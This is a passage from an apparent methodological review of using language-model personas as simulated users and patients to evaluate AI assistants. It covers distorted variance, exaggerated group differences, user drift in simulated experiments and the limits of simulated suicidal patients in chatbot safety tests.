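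In every dataset, using the average answer of the other participants to predict a person's answer was more accurate than asking the model. This isn't practical for most evaluators, because it requires human answers to the same question, and a team with plenty of those would have little need for personas. The average is more useful as a baseline for interpreting accuracy figures. In Twin-2K-500, the simulated people reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which real participants repeated their own earlier answers, while giving everyone the average answer reached 92.6%.

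The models predicted the human averages fairly well. In the Megastudy, simulated and human averages had a correlation of 0.77 across 133 questions. They typically differed by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, or about a third of a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

People answer partly at random, which limits how well anyone could predict their individual answers. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered 49 of the questions twice, about four weeks apart, and about 61% of the variation between people was stable. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3% of the variation, less than a tenth of what a perfect predictor could have explained.

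Most of the stable variation was specific to the question. In the invented example, Ben rates everything higher than average and Chloe rates everything lower, while Ana finds the assistant easy but doesn't trust it. Patterns like Ana's accounted for about 8.5 times as much variation as general tendencies like Ben's and Chloe's. The model captured about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the question-specific patterns, which are usually more useful to a designer.

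### Richer personas and fine-tuning

In the Megastudy, telling the model more about each person helped, but its answers still explained little of the variation between individuals. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with a long record of earlier survey answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with the full record, explaining 2.2% and 2.8%.

The records contained more useful information than the models used. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0%, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

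A persona also helps mainly when it is relevant to the question. In Twin-2K-500, question-specific patterns made up about half of the variation both in people's support for ten policies and in their answers to 29 unrelated questions. The model captured 13.4 percentage points of this variation for the policies and 0.4 for the unrelated questions. Knowing someone's age, job and personality may help a model predict what she thinks of a tax, but it is little help in predicting whether she will find a refund agent patronising.

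Fine-tuning, or training the model further on people's answers, had mixed effects. In the Megastudy it raised the panel's standard deviation from 63% to 93% of the human figure, which would have looked like an improvement on its own. But the question-specific variation that the model captured fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, and the typical error in the averages rose from 8.6 points to 20.3.

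### When the persona decides too much

A simulated panel can match the average and spread of human ratings while badly distorting the differences between groups. Suppose four real novices rate an assistant 2, 4, 4 and 4, and four real experts rate it 2, 2, 2 and 4. In the simulated panel, every novice gives a 4 and every expert gives a 2. Both panels contain four 2s and four 4s, so they have the same mean and standard deviation. But the gap between the novice and expert averages is one point in the human panel and two in the simulated one, where everyone agrees with the rest of their group. Expertise explains 25% of the variance in the human ratings and all of it in the simulated ratings.

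In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) call this *over-determination*. They built one persona from each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of the participant's survey answers, covering country, life situation and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The researchers used the same kind of regression to predict the human answers and each model's answers from the 31 attributes.

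To compare amounts of variation as well as percentages, they calculated

explained variance = R² × variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers.

All the variances in the table are averages over the 15 questions, measured in units of the human variance.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted by the persona (R²) | 19% | 70% | 73% |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
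| Variance predicted by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

*Variance compression* means that answers vary less overall than people's do. GPT-5-mini's answers are clearly compressed, and Gemini's only mildly. Over-determination means that the persona accounts for too much of the variance, and Gemini is no better than GPT-5-mini in this respect. Although Gemini's overall spread is nearly normal, differences between personas produce about three times as much variance in its answers as they do among people, and its answers for the same profile vary far less than those of people who share that profile.

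The balance varies by question. On the question of whether children should learn obedience, the persona-driven variance alone was about 1.2 times the total human variance for both models. Each persona included a line about how much the person valued following rules, and the models relied on it heavily. By contrast, the answers about interest in politics varied very little. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of the personas, while a third of the people gave that answer. Almost none of the personas were "not at all interested", compared with a fifth of the people.

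Random error in human answers explains part of the gap. If people answered these questions about as consistently as those in Twin-2K-500, the persona would explain roughly 32% of the stable human variance instead of 19%, still far below the models' figures. Asking the same persona again doesn't restore the missing disagreement. When Suchecki and Florès put each question to GPT-5-mini three times, the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained.

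The models seem to estimate the typical answer for a profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer that the regression predicted for people with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The estimates of what is typical could also be wrong. The average simulated answer differed from the human average by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini's personas rated other people as fairer than the human respondents did, by more than one standard deviation.

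### Choosing between groups of users

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how such distortions could affect a decision. They gave four models demographic personas and asked them questions from two surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. In one extreme case, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers.

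The study then considered a hypothetical team that uses the answers to pick which group to target. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and pointed to the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the international questions, the models showed a split between groups that did not exist among real people in up to 41% of cases. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. The study simulated only about 100 respondents per question, so some of the wrong choices may be due to chance.

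Personas don't always exaggerate group differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, changed one field of a persona at a time and had models fill in questionnaires about work. Changing the person's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. For education, the personas differed by 0.33 and real people by 0.44. The human sample had only 263 employees, so its group differences are imprecise, but the result is a reason to measure the distortion in each study instead of assuming that every gap is two or three times too large.

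### Answers that fit together too well

An evaluator may also want to know how ratings relate to one another, for example whether users are satisfied because they trust the assistant. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mainly wanted to test such relationships. They conducted a *psychometric audit*, which checks whether questionnaire answers have the structure that makes them usable as measurements.

One study compared 37 models' answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees on 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement and performance. The overall score combined six properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the effects of demographics. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with realistic distributions and correlations, scored 0.82 using data from other employees. Real answers from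 the same 100 people the models imitated scored 0.89.

The simulated employees also used less of the scale. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across the questions averaged 0.79 for simulated employees and 1.19 for people. This does not by itself imply that respondents varied less from one another, since they could differ widely even if each gave nearly the same score to every question.

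Most worrying for researchers, the simulated data contained relationships that the human data didn't support. An *indirect effect* passes through a middle step, as when welcoming change makes employees more engaged and engagement improves their work. The simulated answers showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human answers showed none. A regression trained on simulated answers predicted real employees less accurately than guessing their average would have.

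*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found a similar pattern across 28 models and 52 questions from an American survey. The personas' opinions were more strongly correlated than people's, and accounting for the persona's traits weakened the correlations far more than it did for people. Over-determination would produce this result, because a single line on a persona card can push the answers to many questions in the same direction. In a study of an AI assistant, personas' ratings for trust, ease and usefulness might therefore correlate and seem to confirm a theory about what makes users satisfied.

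### Clicks and preferences

*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) reports even less variety. The study used twelve *first-click tests*, in which people see a picture of a web page, app or diagram and click where they would go to complete a task. The data covered 45 tasks and 3,431 people, and came from real projects by customers of UXtweak, a company that runs a user research platform. All three researchers work for UXtweak, so they have some commercial interest in the question.

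GPT-4.1 received the same images and tasks, plus a list of the places it could click. In one version, it played each participant separately. In another, it received a description of the whole sample and estimated how many people would click on each place.

| | People | One persona at a time | Whole sample at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different places chosen per task | 9.0 | 1.16 | 5.4 |
| Entropy (0 = unanimous, 1 = evenly divided) | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
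| Tasks with a significantly different pattern from people's | – | 96% | 53% |

The individual personas had the age, education and personality of the real participants, but nearly all of them clicked in the same place. Their answers to the multiple-choice and rating questions were just as uniform. The whole-sample version gave more varied answers, but it is a single forecast of what a crowd would do, with no separate users to examine. Its ratings were skewed towards the top in much the same way for every question, while people's ratings were distributed in many different ways, from negative to almost unanimous.

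Whole-sample forecasts can also overstate disagreement. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), by the same researchers, covers 29 tests in which 2,073 people chose their favourite among several designs. GPT-4.1's forecasts usually divided the votes more evenly than people did. Compression therefore isn't constant, and evaluators can't correct for it by widening the spread of every set of answers.

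### When averages and rankings are enough

Defenders of synthetic users can accept most of these findings. A designer with six early ideas only needs to know which two to develop, and a panel of personas whose ratings are too positive or too uniform can still rank the ideas correctly.

Some evidence suggests that simulated users can rank products and AI systems much as people do. Suchecki and Florès cite a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive of 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. A model wrote free-text reactions to the products, and a program converted them into ratings. The resulting product ranking agreed with the human ranking about 90% as well as one set of human ratings agreed with another. In SimulatorArena's tutoring experiment, simulated users' ratings also put nine AI assistants in nearly the same order as human ratings did.

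Rankings are most reliable when the options' ratings are far apart. If an error of a third of a point, as in the Megastudy, affects two versions differently, it probably won't reverse the order of averages of 4.5 and 3.0, but it could easily reverse 4.2 and 4.1. Teams often compare options that are closer together than they realise. GPT-4.1 predicted the most-clicked place in 71% of the first-click tasks but the favourite design in only 53% of the preference tests. Guessing would be right half the time in a test with two designs. Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 raised the figure for favourite designs to 65%.

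The consequences of a mistake matter as much as the accuracy of the forecast. A 71% chance of finding the most popular option may be good enough for deciding what to show real users, but it is a poor basis for skipping them, because nothing in the simulated data identifies the 29% of tasks in which the forecast is wrong.

A ranking is not enough for some early decisions. For example, a team might use a simulated panel to decide how many people to recruit for a later study. The required number is proportional to the variance of the ratings and inversely proportional to the square of the difference the team hopes to detect. If the simulated standard deviation is 0.63 of the real one, the team will recruit about 40% of the people it needs. If the panel also shows a difference twice as large as the real one, the team will recruit only about 10%, or ten people per group when it needs 100.

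Suchecki and Florès consider synthetic respondents suitable for exploring the direction of an effect, trying out questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population. Using them to find confusing wording in a questionnaire is reasonable, but using them to choose the answer options is risky, because simulated beginners in the Korean survey almost never chose the lowest answer. The advice about broad segments is harder to accept. Using personas led to the wrong segment at least half the time in Chen and colleagues' study, and Suchecki and Florès's own results show why the gaps between segments can be exaggerated.

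### Claims about novices and experts

A claim that experts trust an assistant less than novices do depends on both the gap between the groups and the disagreement within them. Researchers often express such a gap as a *standardised difference*,

d = (difference between the group averages) / (standard deviation within the groups).

Over-determination inflates d by making the numerator (the difference between personas) too large and the denominator (the standard deviation within a profile) too small. In Suchecki and Florès's data, Gemini's persona-driven variance was 3.2 times the human figure, so its differences between personas were about √3.2, or 1.8, times as large as the human ones. Its standard deviation within a profile was 0.56 times the human one. If expertise behaved like the average attribute in that study, d would be 1.8 / 0.56, or about 3.2, times as large as the human value. The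 same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives 3.7.

If the real difference is small (d = 0.2), a study with 50 real experts and 50 real novices would give a usual test statistic of about 1, well below the 2 that researchers normally require. The same study with Gemini's personas would give about 3.2, and the difference would look conclusive. Adding more personas would increase the statistic but leave the exaggeration unchanged, so the result would look stronger without being more accurate.

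The difference between expert and novice personas' ratings may also be in the wrong direction, and a line on the persona card about the expert's critical attitude would exaggerate it further. Finding no difference is no more reliable. Personas might all give the assistant a 5, just as nearly all of them chose the same place to click, while real experts and novices disagree about it.

A shop could reasonably use both kinds of persona to look for problems that one kind of customer might have, or to check whether version B gets the higher average rating from both. But if the simulated experts rate version B 3 and the simulated novices rate it 4.5, the shop has learned only how the model's rating changes when the card describes an expert instead of a novice.

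## Running experiments in which simulated users see different conditions

An evaluator can keep the persona cards the same and change something about the assistant, such as its version, its tone or what users hear about it. With people, this is an ordinary randomised experiment. A coin toss decides which condition each person sees, and the toss can't affect anyone's age, politics or opinion of AI. The two groups therefore differ only by chance at the start, and any difference in their ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the condition.

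The reasoning behind random assignment depends on the participants existing before they are assigned. A persona card describes only a small part of a person, and the language model infers the rest from everything in its prompt, including the condition, so the same card can produce different people in different conditions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats randomisation in simulated tests as holding "by construction", but this is true only of the cards, because the model infers the people after the cards are assigned.

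### An assistant described as superhuman

Suppose a persona card says only that Tom Reyes is 34 and plays StarCraft at weekends. In half the runs, the prompt tells Tom that his AI practice partner is "superhuman". In the model's training text, people who discuss superhuman AI probably follow technology news more closely than the average player, so the word may lead the model to write Tom as an AI enthusiast more often in those runs.

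| | No label | "Superhuman" |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Tom is an enthusiast | 30% | 60% |
| Trust rating from an enthusiastic Tom | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Trust rating from any other Tom | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| **Average trust rating** | **3.3** | **3.4** |

The label lowers trust by 0.2 for both kinds of Tom, yet the average rises by 0.1.

Chua and colleagues randomly assigned their StarCraft and chatbot personas to conditions like these and checked that each persona had understood what it was told about the AI. This check can't show whether the label also changed the simulated person. The AI's behaviour differed between conditions too, because it was "calibrated to the assigned disclosure condition", and the chatbot sometimes mentioned its advanced reasoning when the prompt had disclosed it. The design would therefore not isolate the effect of the word "superhuman", even with real participants.

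### The first evidence, from grocery prices

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) noticed the problem when they varied the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice the normal price. They first left blanks in the prompt for GPT-4o-mini to fill in. When the current price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, but an experiment on price has to hold those other details constant.

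They then asked whether the customer would buy. Among 991 real people, purchases fell as the price rose, but the simulated purchases rose at first and then fell, even without the zero price.

Gui and Toubia blame an ambiguous prompt. It could be read as asking what a customer does when an experimenter sets the price, written P(purchase | do(price)), or what customers do in shops where that happens to be the price, P(purchase | price). The correct answers differ, so no model, however capable, can get both right with the same reply.

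### User drift

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, developed this observation into a general account in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who tries two AI health coaches. The first talks technically about exercise and the second speaks in general terms, so the model may portray him as a serious athlete with the first and as someone less active with the second. If he prefers the second coach, it may be the better one, or he may have become easier to please.

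They call this *user drift*. It differs from a persona gradually slipping out of character during a single conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested reminders that slowed this slippage but did not stop it.

Let L be the attributes on the card, x a full description of a person, a the condition and Y the rating. In a real experiment, the average rating in condition a is

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L).

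In a simulated one, it is

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L).

Only the last term differs. In the real experiment, the mix of people is the same in both conditions, while in the simulation it depends on the condition. Lin and colleagues show that

observed effect = true effect + selection bias,

where the selection bias is the change in ratings that comes purely from swapping one mix of people for the other. For Tom, going from 30% to 60% enthusiasts adds 0.3 in either condition, so 0.1 = −0.2 + 0.3. The bias can enlarge an effect, hide it or reverse it.

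### Detecting drift

Nobody can observe everything the model has assumed about a person, but an evaluator can ask about something the condition could not have changed, such as the user's race. Epidemiologists call this a *negative control outcome*. Lin and colleagues compare the answers in the two conditions using the *total variation distance*,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | condition 1) − P(z | condition 0)|,

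where z runs over the possible answers. If 50% of runs in one condition say they are Democrats and 50% Republicans, and the other condition splits 70% to 30%, the distance is 0.2.

The distance is above zero even without drift, because small samples differ by chance. For a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly, the distance would average about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with 5. An evaluator can find a study's noise level by running the same condition twice.

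Lin and colleagues tested six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave most models 100 personas, each defined only by age and sex, and ran every persona 30 times in each condition. Gemini had 10 personas and 5 runs.

In the first experiment, simulated users read a statement in favour of either stricter border security or immigration reform, then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority. In the other two, they asked an AI agent to recommend a book or a film. The agent praised or criticised a particular title for several turns, and the users rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read or watch it. The researchers asked each control question in a separate copy of the conversation, so no answer could influence another.

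Lin and colleagues found substantial differences in the control answers across models and all three experiments before any correction. Gemma-3-4B drifted most in the survey, but it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from limited clues, but Gemma-3-4B's survey result doesn't fit that explanation well.

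Some of their controls are also debatable. The survey asked for opinions on five other policies, including terrorism, and a statement about national security could change a real person's answer about terrorism. Race and citizenship are safer controls because the statement wouldn't change them.

### How far the remedy worked

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to write the drifting attributes onto the card:

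1. Run both conditions and ask the simulated users for two more attributes, such as region and income.
2. For each persona, pool the answers from both conditions and draw one at random.
3. Add it to the card and start new conversations in both conditions.
4. Repeat until the distance on the control questions is small enough.

Drawing from both conditions prevents either one from determining who the person is. The researchers added six demographic attributes this way, then answers to 20 questions related to the topic.

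In the survey, the remedy reduced drift overall, but for several models drift first increased as region, income, education and marital status were added to the card. Adding religion and the topic-related answers then reduced it. Adding standard demographics, as most persona studies do, can therefore make a comparison worse. In the recommendation experiments, drift fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B with both books and films, and for every other model except GPT-OSS-20B with at least one of them.

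The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues had no human results for the same interventions to compare against. With books, the estimated effect sometimes kept changing while the measured drift stayed flat, so the control questions did not capture everything that was changing.

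A persona card can also fix something that the condition ought to change. One of the added survey answers was the user's view of how immigration affects the local economy, which the pro-reform statement addresses directly. If the statement would change a real person's view, fixing that view on the card removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Attributes that were settled before the experiment, such as occupation, don't have this problem.

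### Fixing more attributes

An evaluator can also write fuller cards from the start. The tool in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has a model write each persona's biography before it sees the study, so the condition can't influence what goes into it. But more detail is not always better. Gui and Toubia added attributes from real people's survey records to the cards and compared simulated purchases with human ones:

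| Attributes on the card | Average error in purchase probability |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.225 |
| 15, adding attitude to spending | 0.097 |
| 18, adding patience with money and risk aversion | 0.141 |
| 30, adding financial skills, decision style, personality and others | 0.193 |

Gui and Toubia suspect that a model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. When they fixed the price of a rival cola, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise, although many real shoppers never compare the two prices. They always added the attributes in the same order, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of attributes from the effect of the particular ones added late. More detailed cards may also increase over-determination, where the card determines the rating whatever the assistant does.

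Neutral attributes are particularly hard to hold constant. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing one trait, such as appetite for risk, also changed an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case. When the persona card stated a clear colour preference, the choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases. When the card said the person had no preference, the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. Giving personas long life stories did not solve the problem. An evaluator therefore can't rely on "has no strong opinion about AI" to keep a persona neutral.

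### Measuring what should stay the same

Control questions reveal some drift without adding anything to the card. But they require extra runs and detect drift only in the attributes the evaluator thought to ask about.

Answers to direct questions can also be falsely reassuring. In another test by Ren and colleagues, personas with no colour preference chose between two investment funds. When the riskier fund had a vivid colour label and the safer one a muted label, changing the persona from cautious to risk-seeking raised the share of choices for the riskier fund by 95.0 percentage points. Swapping the labels reduced that increase to 69.5 points. These are averages across five models, of which three were strongly affected and two were not. Yet two of the affected models, when asked, correctly reported the persona's colour neutrality at least 97% of the time. A control should therefore include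 an unrelated choice as well as a question about the persona.

### Showing one persona both conditions

If a simulated user tries both versions of an assistant in one conversation, the simulated person is more likely to stay the same, but the first version affects the rating of the second. Researchers usually vary the order to balance this out, but *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) warns that the effects may not cancel. For example, a poor assistant might make the next one seem excellent, while a good one might have little effect on the next rating. Seeing both versions also makes the experiment's purpose obvious.

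Separate conversations with the same persona card avoid these effects but allow drift again. Nakajima (2026) points out in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* that pairing results by prompt does not guarantee pairing them by person.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, built unusually full personas from the answers real participants gave before two experiments on climate attitudes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered as each person in both conditions, in separate conversations. Information about what other people think shifted the simulated users' beliefs about social norms by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for the real participants. The simulation still passed three of four tests of whether its effects on people's intentions were close enough to the human ones. The human effects on intentions were so small that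 a simulation that ignored the information completely would have passed all four. Before running such a test, an evaluator should check whether a prediction of no effect would pass.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Researchers normally keep participants *blind* to the hypothesis so that they don't act it out. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that models can also behave differently when the prompt names the experiment. Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants all give the same obviously wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the prompt didn't mention the experiment, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it. About a third of people go along. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models.

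Gui and Toubia recommend the opposite, telling the model that the price is random and giving the range. This reduced errors by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. However, some of the improvement may come from a change of role, because the blind prompt told the model to be a customer, while the other told it to be an expert predicting what a customer would do.

An evaluator can follow both recommendations by telling the model how the conditions were assigned but not what result is expected. However, the model is then forecasting an experiment instead of playing a user. That makes little sense if it also has to hold a conversation, so a blind prompt with control questions is probably the better choice in that case.

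### Placebo conditions

A *placebo condition* changes the prompt in a similar way but leaves out what is being tested. Tom's prompt could describe the AI as "recently updated", in a sentence as long as the one that calls it "superhuman". If his trust rises as much as it does with "superhuman", the increase probably comes from adding any such description.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. When Nakajima reworded and moved one sentence in the instructions for a cooperation game, GPT-4.1, playing without a persona, went from cooperating 0 times out of 40 to 37 times out of 40.

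*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a placebo test in which language-model judges' average confidence in their decisions was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with an empty one. The empty explanation therefore produced most of the small increase. Adding a placebo to a two-condition study increases the number of runs by at least half. The placebo's wording may also suggest a different kind of user to the model, so it is worth trying several wordings.

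### Describing an assistant or letting the user talk to it

In many studies, the simulated user never interacts with the system being evaluated. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which consists of descriptions of a person and a situation, and a questionnaire. If the prompt includes "the assistant answered quickly and accurately", the rating measures the model's prediction of how such a person would react to an assistant like that. The actual assistant's speed and accuracy don't affect the rating.

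Describing a condition to simulated users is more defensible in survey experiments, where human participants also only read a text. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's forecasts for 70 such experiments and found a correlation of 0.81 between the predicted and real effects. But 58 predictions passed a test of closeness to the human result, and for 42 of those, a prediction of zero would also have passed.

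In a real interaction, the assistant can do something the evaluator didn't anticipate, such as asking for the order number twice, and the simulated user has to respond. The rating afterwards is still a model's prediction of how a person would feel. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers who talked to a shopping assistant matched people in task completion and number of turns, but people reported more satisfaction and trust. Real interactions also cost more, and simulated users can still drift during them, as Lin and colleagues found in their book and film conversations.

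Simulated users may also respond to different parts of an experiment than people do. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied an AI agent's warmth, expertise and openness about its reasoning, among other features, in 2,000 simulated conversations and with 290 people. The simulated users' personalities strongly influenced the results. With people, the agent's features mattered much more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only 25 of the people scored low on agreeableness, so there was little chance of seeing that trait's effect. Still, a developer who relied on the simulation might have dropped the feature that mattered most to real users.

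## Testing health and crisis responses with simulated patients

Simulated patients let a developer see how a chatbot handles a dangerous conversation before any real patient has one. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicidal plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT, so even a rare fault would affect many of them. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) considered having people play the patients in *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, but decided against it because it raised ethical questions, would be expensive and couldn't be automated. They also rejected fixed scripts, which can't react to what the chatbot says. Testing a chatbot with their simulated patients costs about $220.

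### Simulated and human participants seeking medical advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues compared simulated participants with human ones on a less dangerous subject in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten. The participants had to name conditions that might be the cause and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

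When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They chose the right course of action in under 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. People often left out details that the model needed, and some did not take up a correct suggestion.

Bean and colleagues then had a language model play the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the human figure, and their results predicted the human ones poorly. A developer who tested only with simulated participants would have missed the main finding, that the chatbots gave people no advantage. But the human participants were also acting, like the people in the tau-bench studies, since none had the illness described.

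Evaluators have no such comparison for suicidal crises, so they ask clinicians to read simulated conversations and judge both the patient and the chatbot.

### How well clinicians recovered the assigned risk

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on an early version of VERA-MH. Clinicians at Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the test, wrote ten patient profiles. Each had a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a level of disclosure (low, moderate or high). A patient with low disclosure is supposed to hint at suicidal thoughts, while one with high disclosure is supposed to state them openly.

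Three language models played each profile with each of three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians from a group of six read each conversation without knowing which chatbot it involved. They rated whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the patient to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. They also estimated the patient's risk and disclosure. The researchers compared these estimates with the profiles, leaving out one clinician who had helped write the profiles.

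| | Suicide risk | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings compared with the profile | 208 | 178 |
| Ratings that matched the assigned level | 71.6% | 36.5% |
| Mismatches in which clinicians chose a lower level | 53 of 59 | 55 of 113 |

The patients matched the risk levels in their profiles fairly well, although they tended to seem less at risk than specified. Clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched the profiles about as often as random guesses would, which is a third of the time with three equally common levels. Bentley and colleagues point out that 78% of the disclosure mismatches were off by only one level, but random guesses with the same distribution as the clinicians' ratings would give about 73%.

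Patients who only hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise. If the simulated patients meant to be guarded talked much like the open ones, a good score is weak evidence that the chatbot can pick up hints. Bentley and colleagues accept that the mismatch reduces confidence in this part of the test.

Ratings of realism were also mixed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the simulated patients received a median of 4 for how realistic they seemed as people with mental-health concerns, but 3 for how they communicated. The average communication rating ranged from 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the patient to 3.21 when Gemini 3 did. Clinicians complained mostly of repetition, which the team has since tried to reduce by helping the simulated patients remember what they have already said. Belli and colleagues doubt that clinicians are the right judges of realism, because they know how people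 talk in therapy, whereas people are usually more direct with chatbots.

The clinicians agreed well with one another about the chatbots' behaviour, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. A GPT-4o judge using the same scoring guide agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81, and three other models agreed with it at between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority view is steadier than any one person's and therefore easier to agree with, so these figures don't show that the models are better judges than clinicians.

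The judges were less reliable at spotting dangerous behaviour. A majority of clinicians found high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the four judges caught 77% to 85% of them. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring guide, so outside clinicians might agree less. Agreement about the chatbot also doesn't make up for a simulated patient that failed to behave as assigned.

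### A crisis protocol that never came into use

A simulated patient can fail to show the danger it was assigned. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, tested a chatbot for people aged 14 to 29. Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which patients plan activities likely to improve their mood. GPT-4o delivered it in German in a single session with seven phases. Its instructions included a crisis protocol for referring users to emergency services if they disclosed suicidal thoughts.

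GPT-4o also played the patients. The researchers started from four clinical case descriptions and varied seven characteristics, including severity of depression, willingness to disclose and attitude to chatbots. Ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees rated 48 sessions on scales from 0 to 6.

| Measure | Average rating (0–6) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the behavioural activation | 4.03 |
| Safety of the chatbot's messages | 5.90 |
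| Authenticity of the simulated patients | 2.75 |
| Difficulty of the simulated patients | 1.23 |

The chatbot completed all seven phases every time, and 13 of the 14 components of the treatment averaged above 3, the level that counts as satisfactory for human therapists. Forty-four of the 48 sessions received the top safety rating.

The severely depressed personas included suicidal thoughts, but no simulated patient disclosed them, so the crisis protocol was never triggered. The published example is Kira, a 29-year-old who has lost her job and feels worthless. According to her card, she sometimes thinks about ending her life, answers the chatbot's questions in detail, and willingly shares examples from her life.

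The study doesn't establish why the patients kept quiet. One likely reason is that the session gave them little occasion to speak. The chatbot asked about mood, but none of the seven phases (introduction, explaining the treatment, finding activities, planning them, solving problems, choosing rewards and closing) was devoted to asking about suicide. The experts also found the patients very compliant, and a patient who goes along with whatever the chatbot raises can spend the whole session choosing activities. Using the same model for the chatbot and the patients may have made the conversation run even more smoothly.

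The researchers checked severity beforehand using the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with nine questions worth up to 3 points each. A persona needed 20 points to count as severe, so it could qualify while scoring 0 on the question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Each persona filled in the questionnaire in a separate prompt, so its answers were not part of the later conversation. This was a reasonable manipulation check for depression, but it couldn't show whether a persona would mention suicide to the chatbot.

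The experts' safety ratings may have been accurate for the messages they read. The ratings support the claim that the chatbot rarely writes something harmful while helping a cooperative patient plan activities. They don't show how it would respond to a suicidal patient, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues say that such testing can't establish safety in a crisis.

### Counting how often the hazard arose

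The chance of a failure in a conversation can be split into two parts:

P(failure) = P(hazard arises) × P(failure | hazard arises).

A chatbot that mishandles half of all suicidal disclosures will show no failures in a test where nobody discloses suicidal thoughts. But if 1% of real conversations contain such a disclosure, 10,000 conversations will include about 100, and the chatbot will mishandle about 50 of them.

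A safety result should therefore come with an *exposure count*, the number of conversations in which the hazard actually arose. For the behavioural-activation study, it would look like this:

| What to count | Number |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 48 |
| Sessions with a severely depressed persona | About 16, if the three severity levels were equally common |
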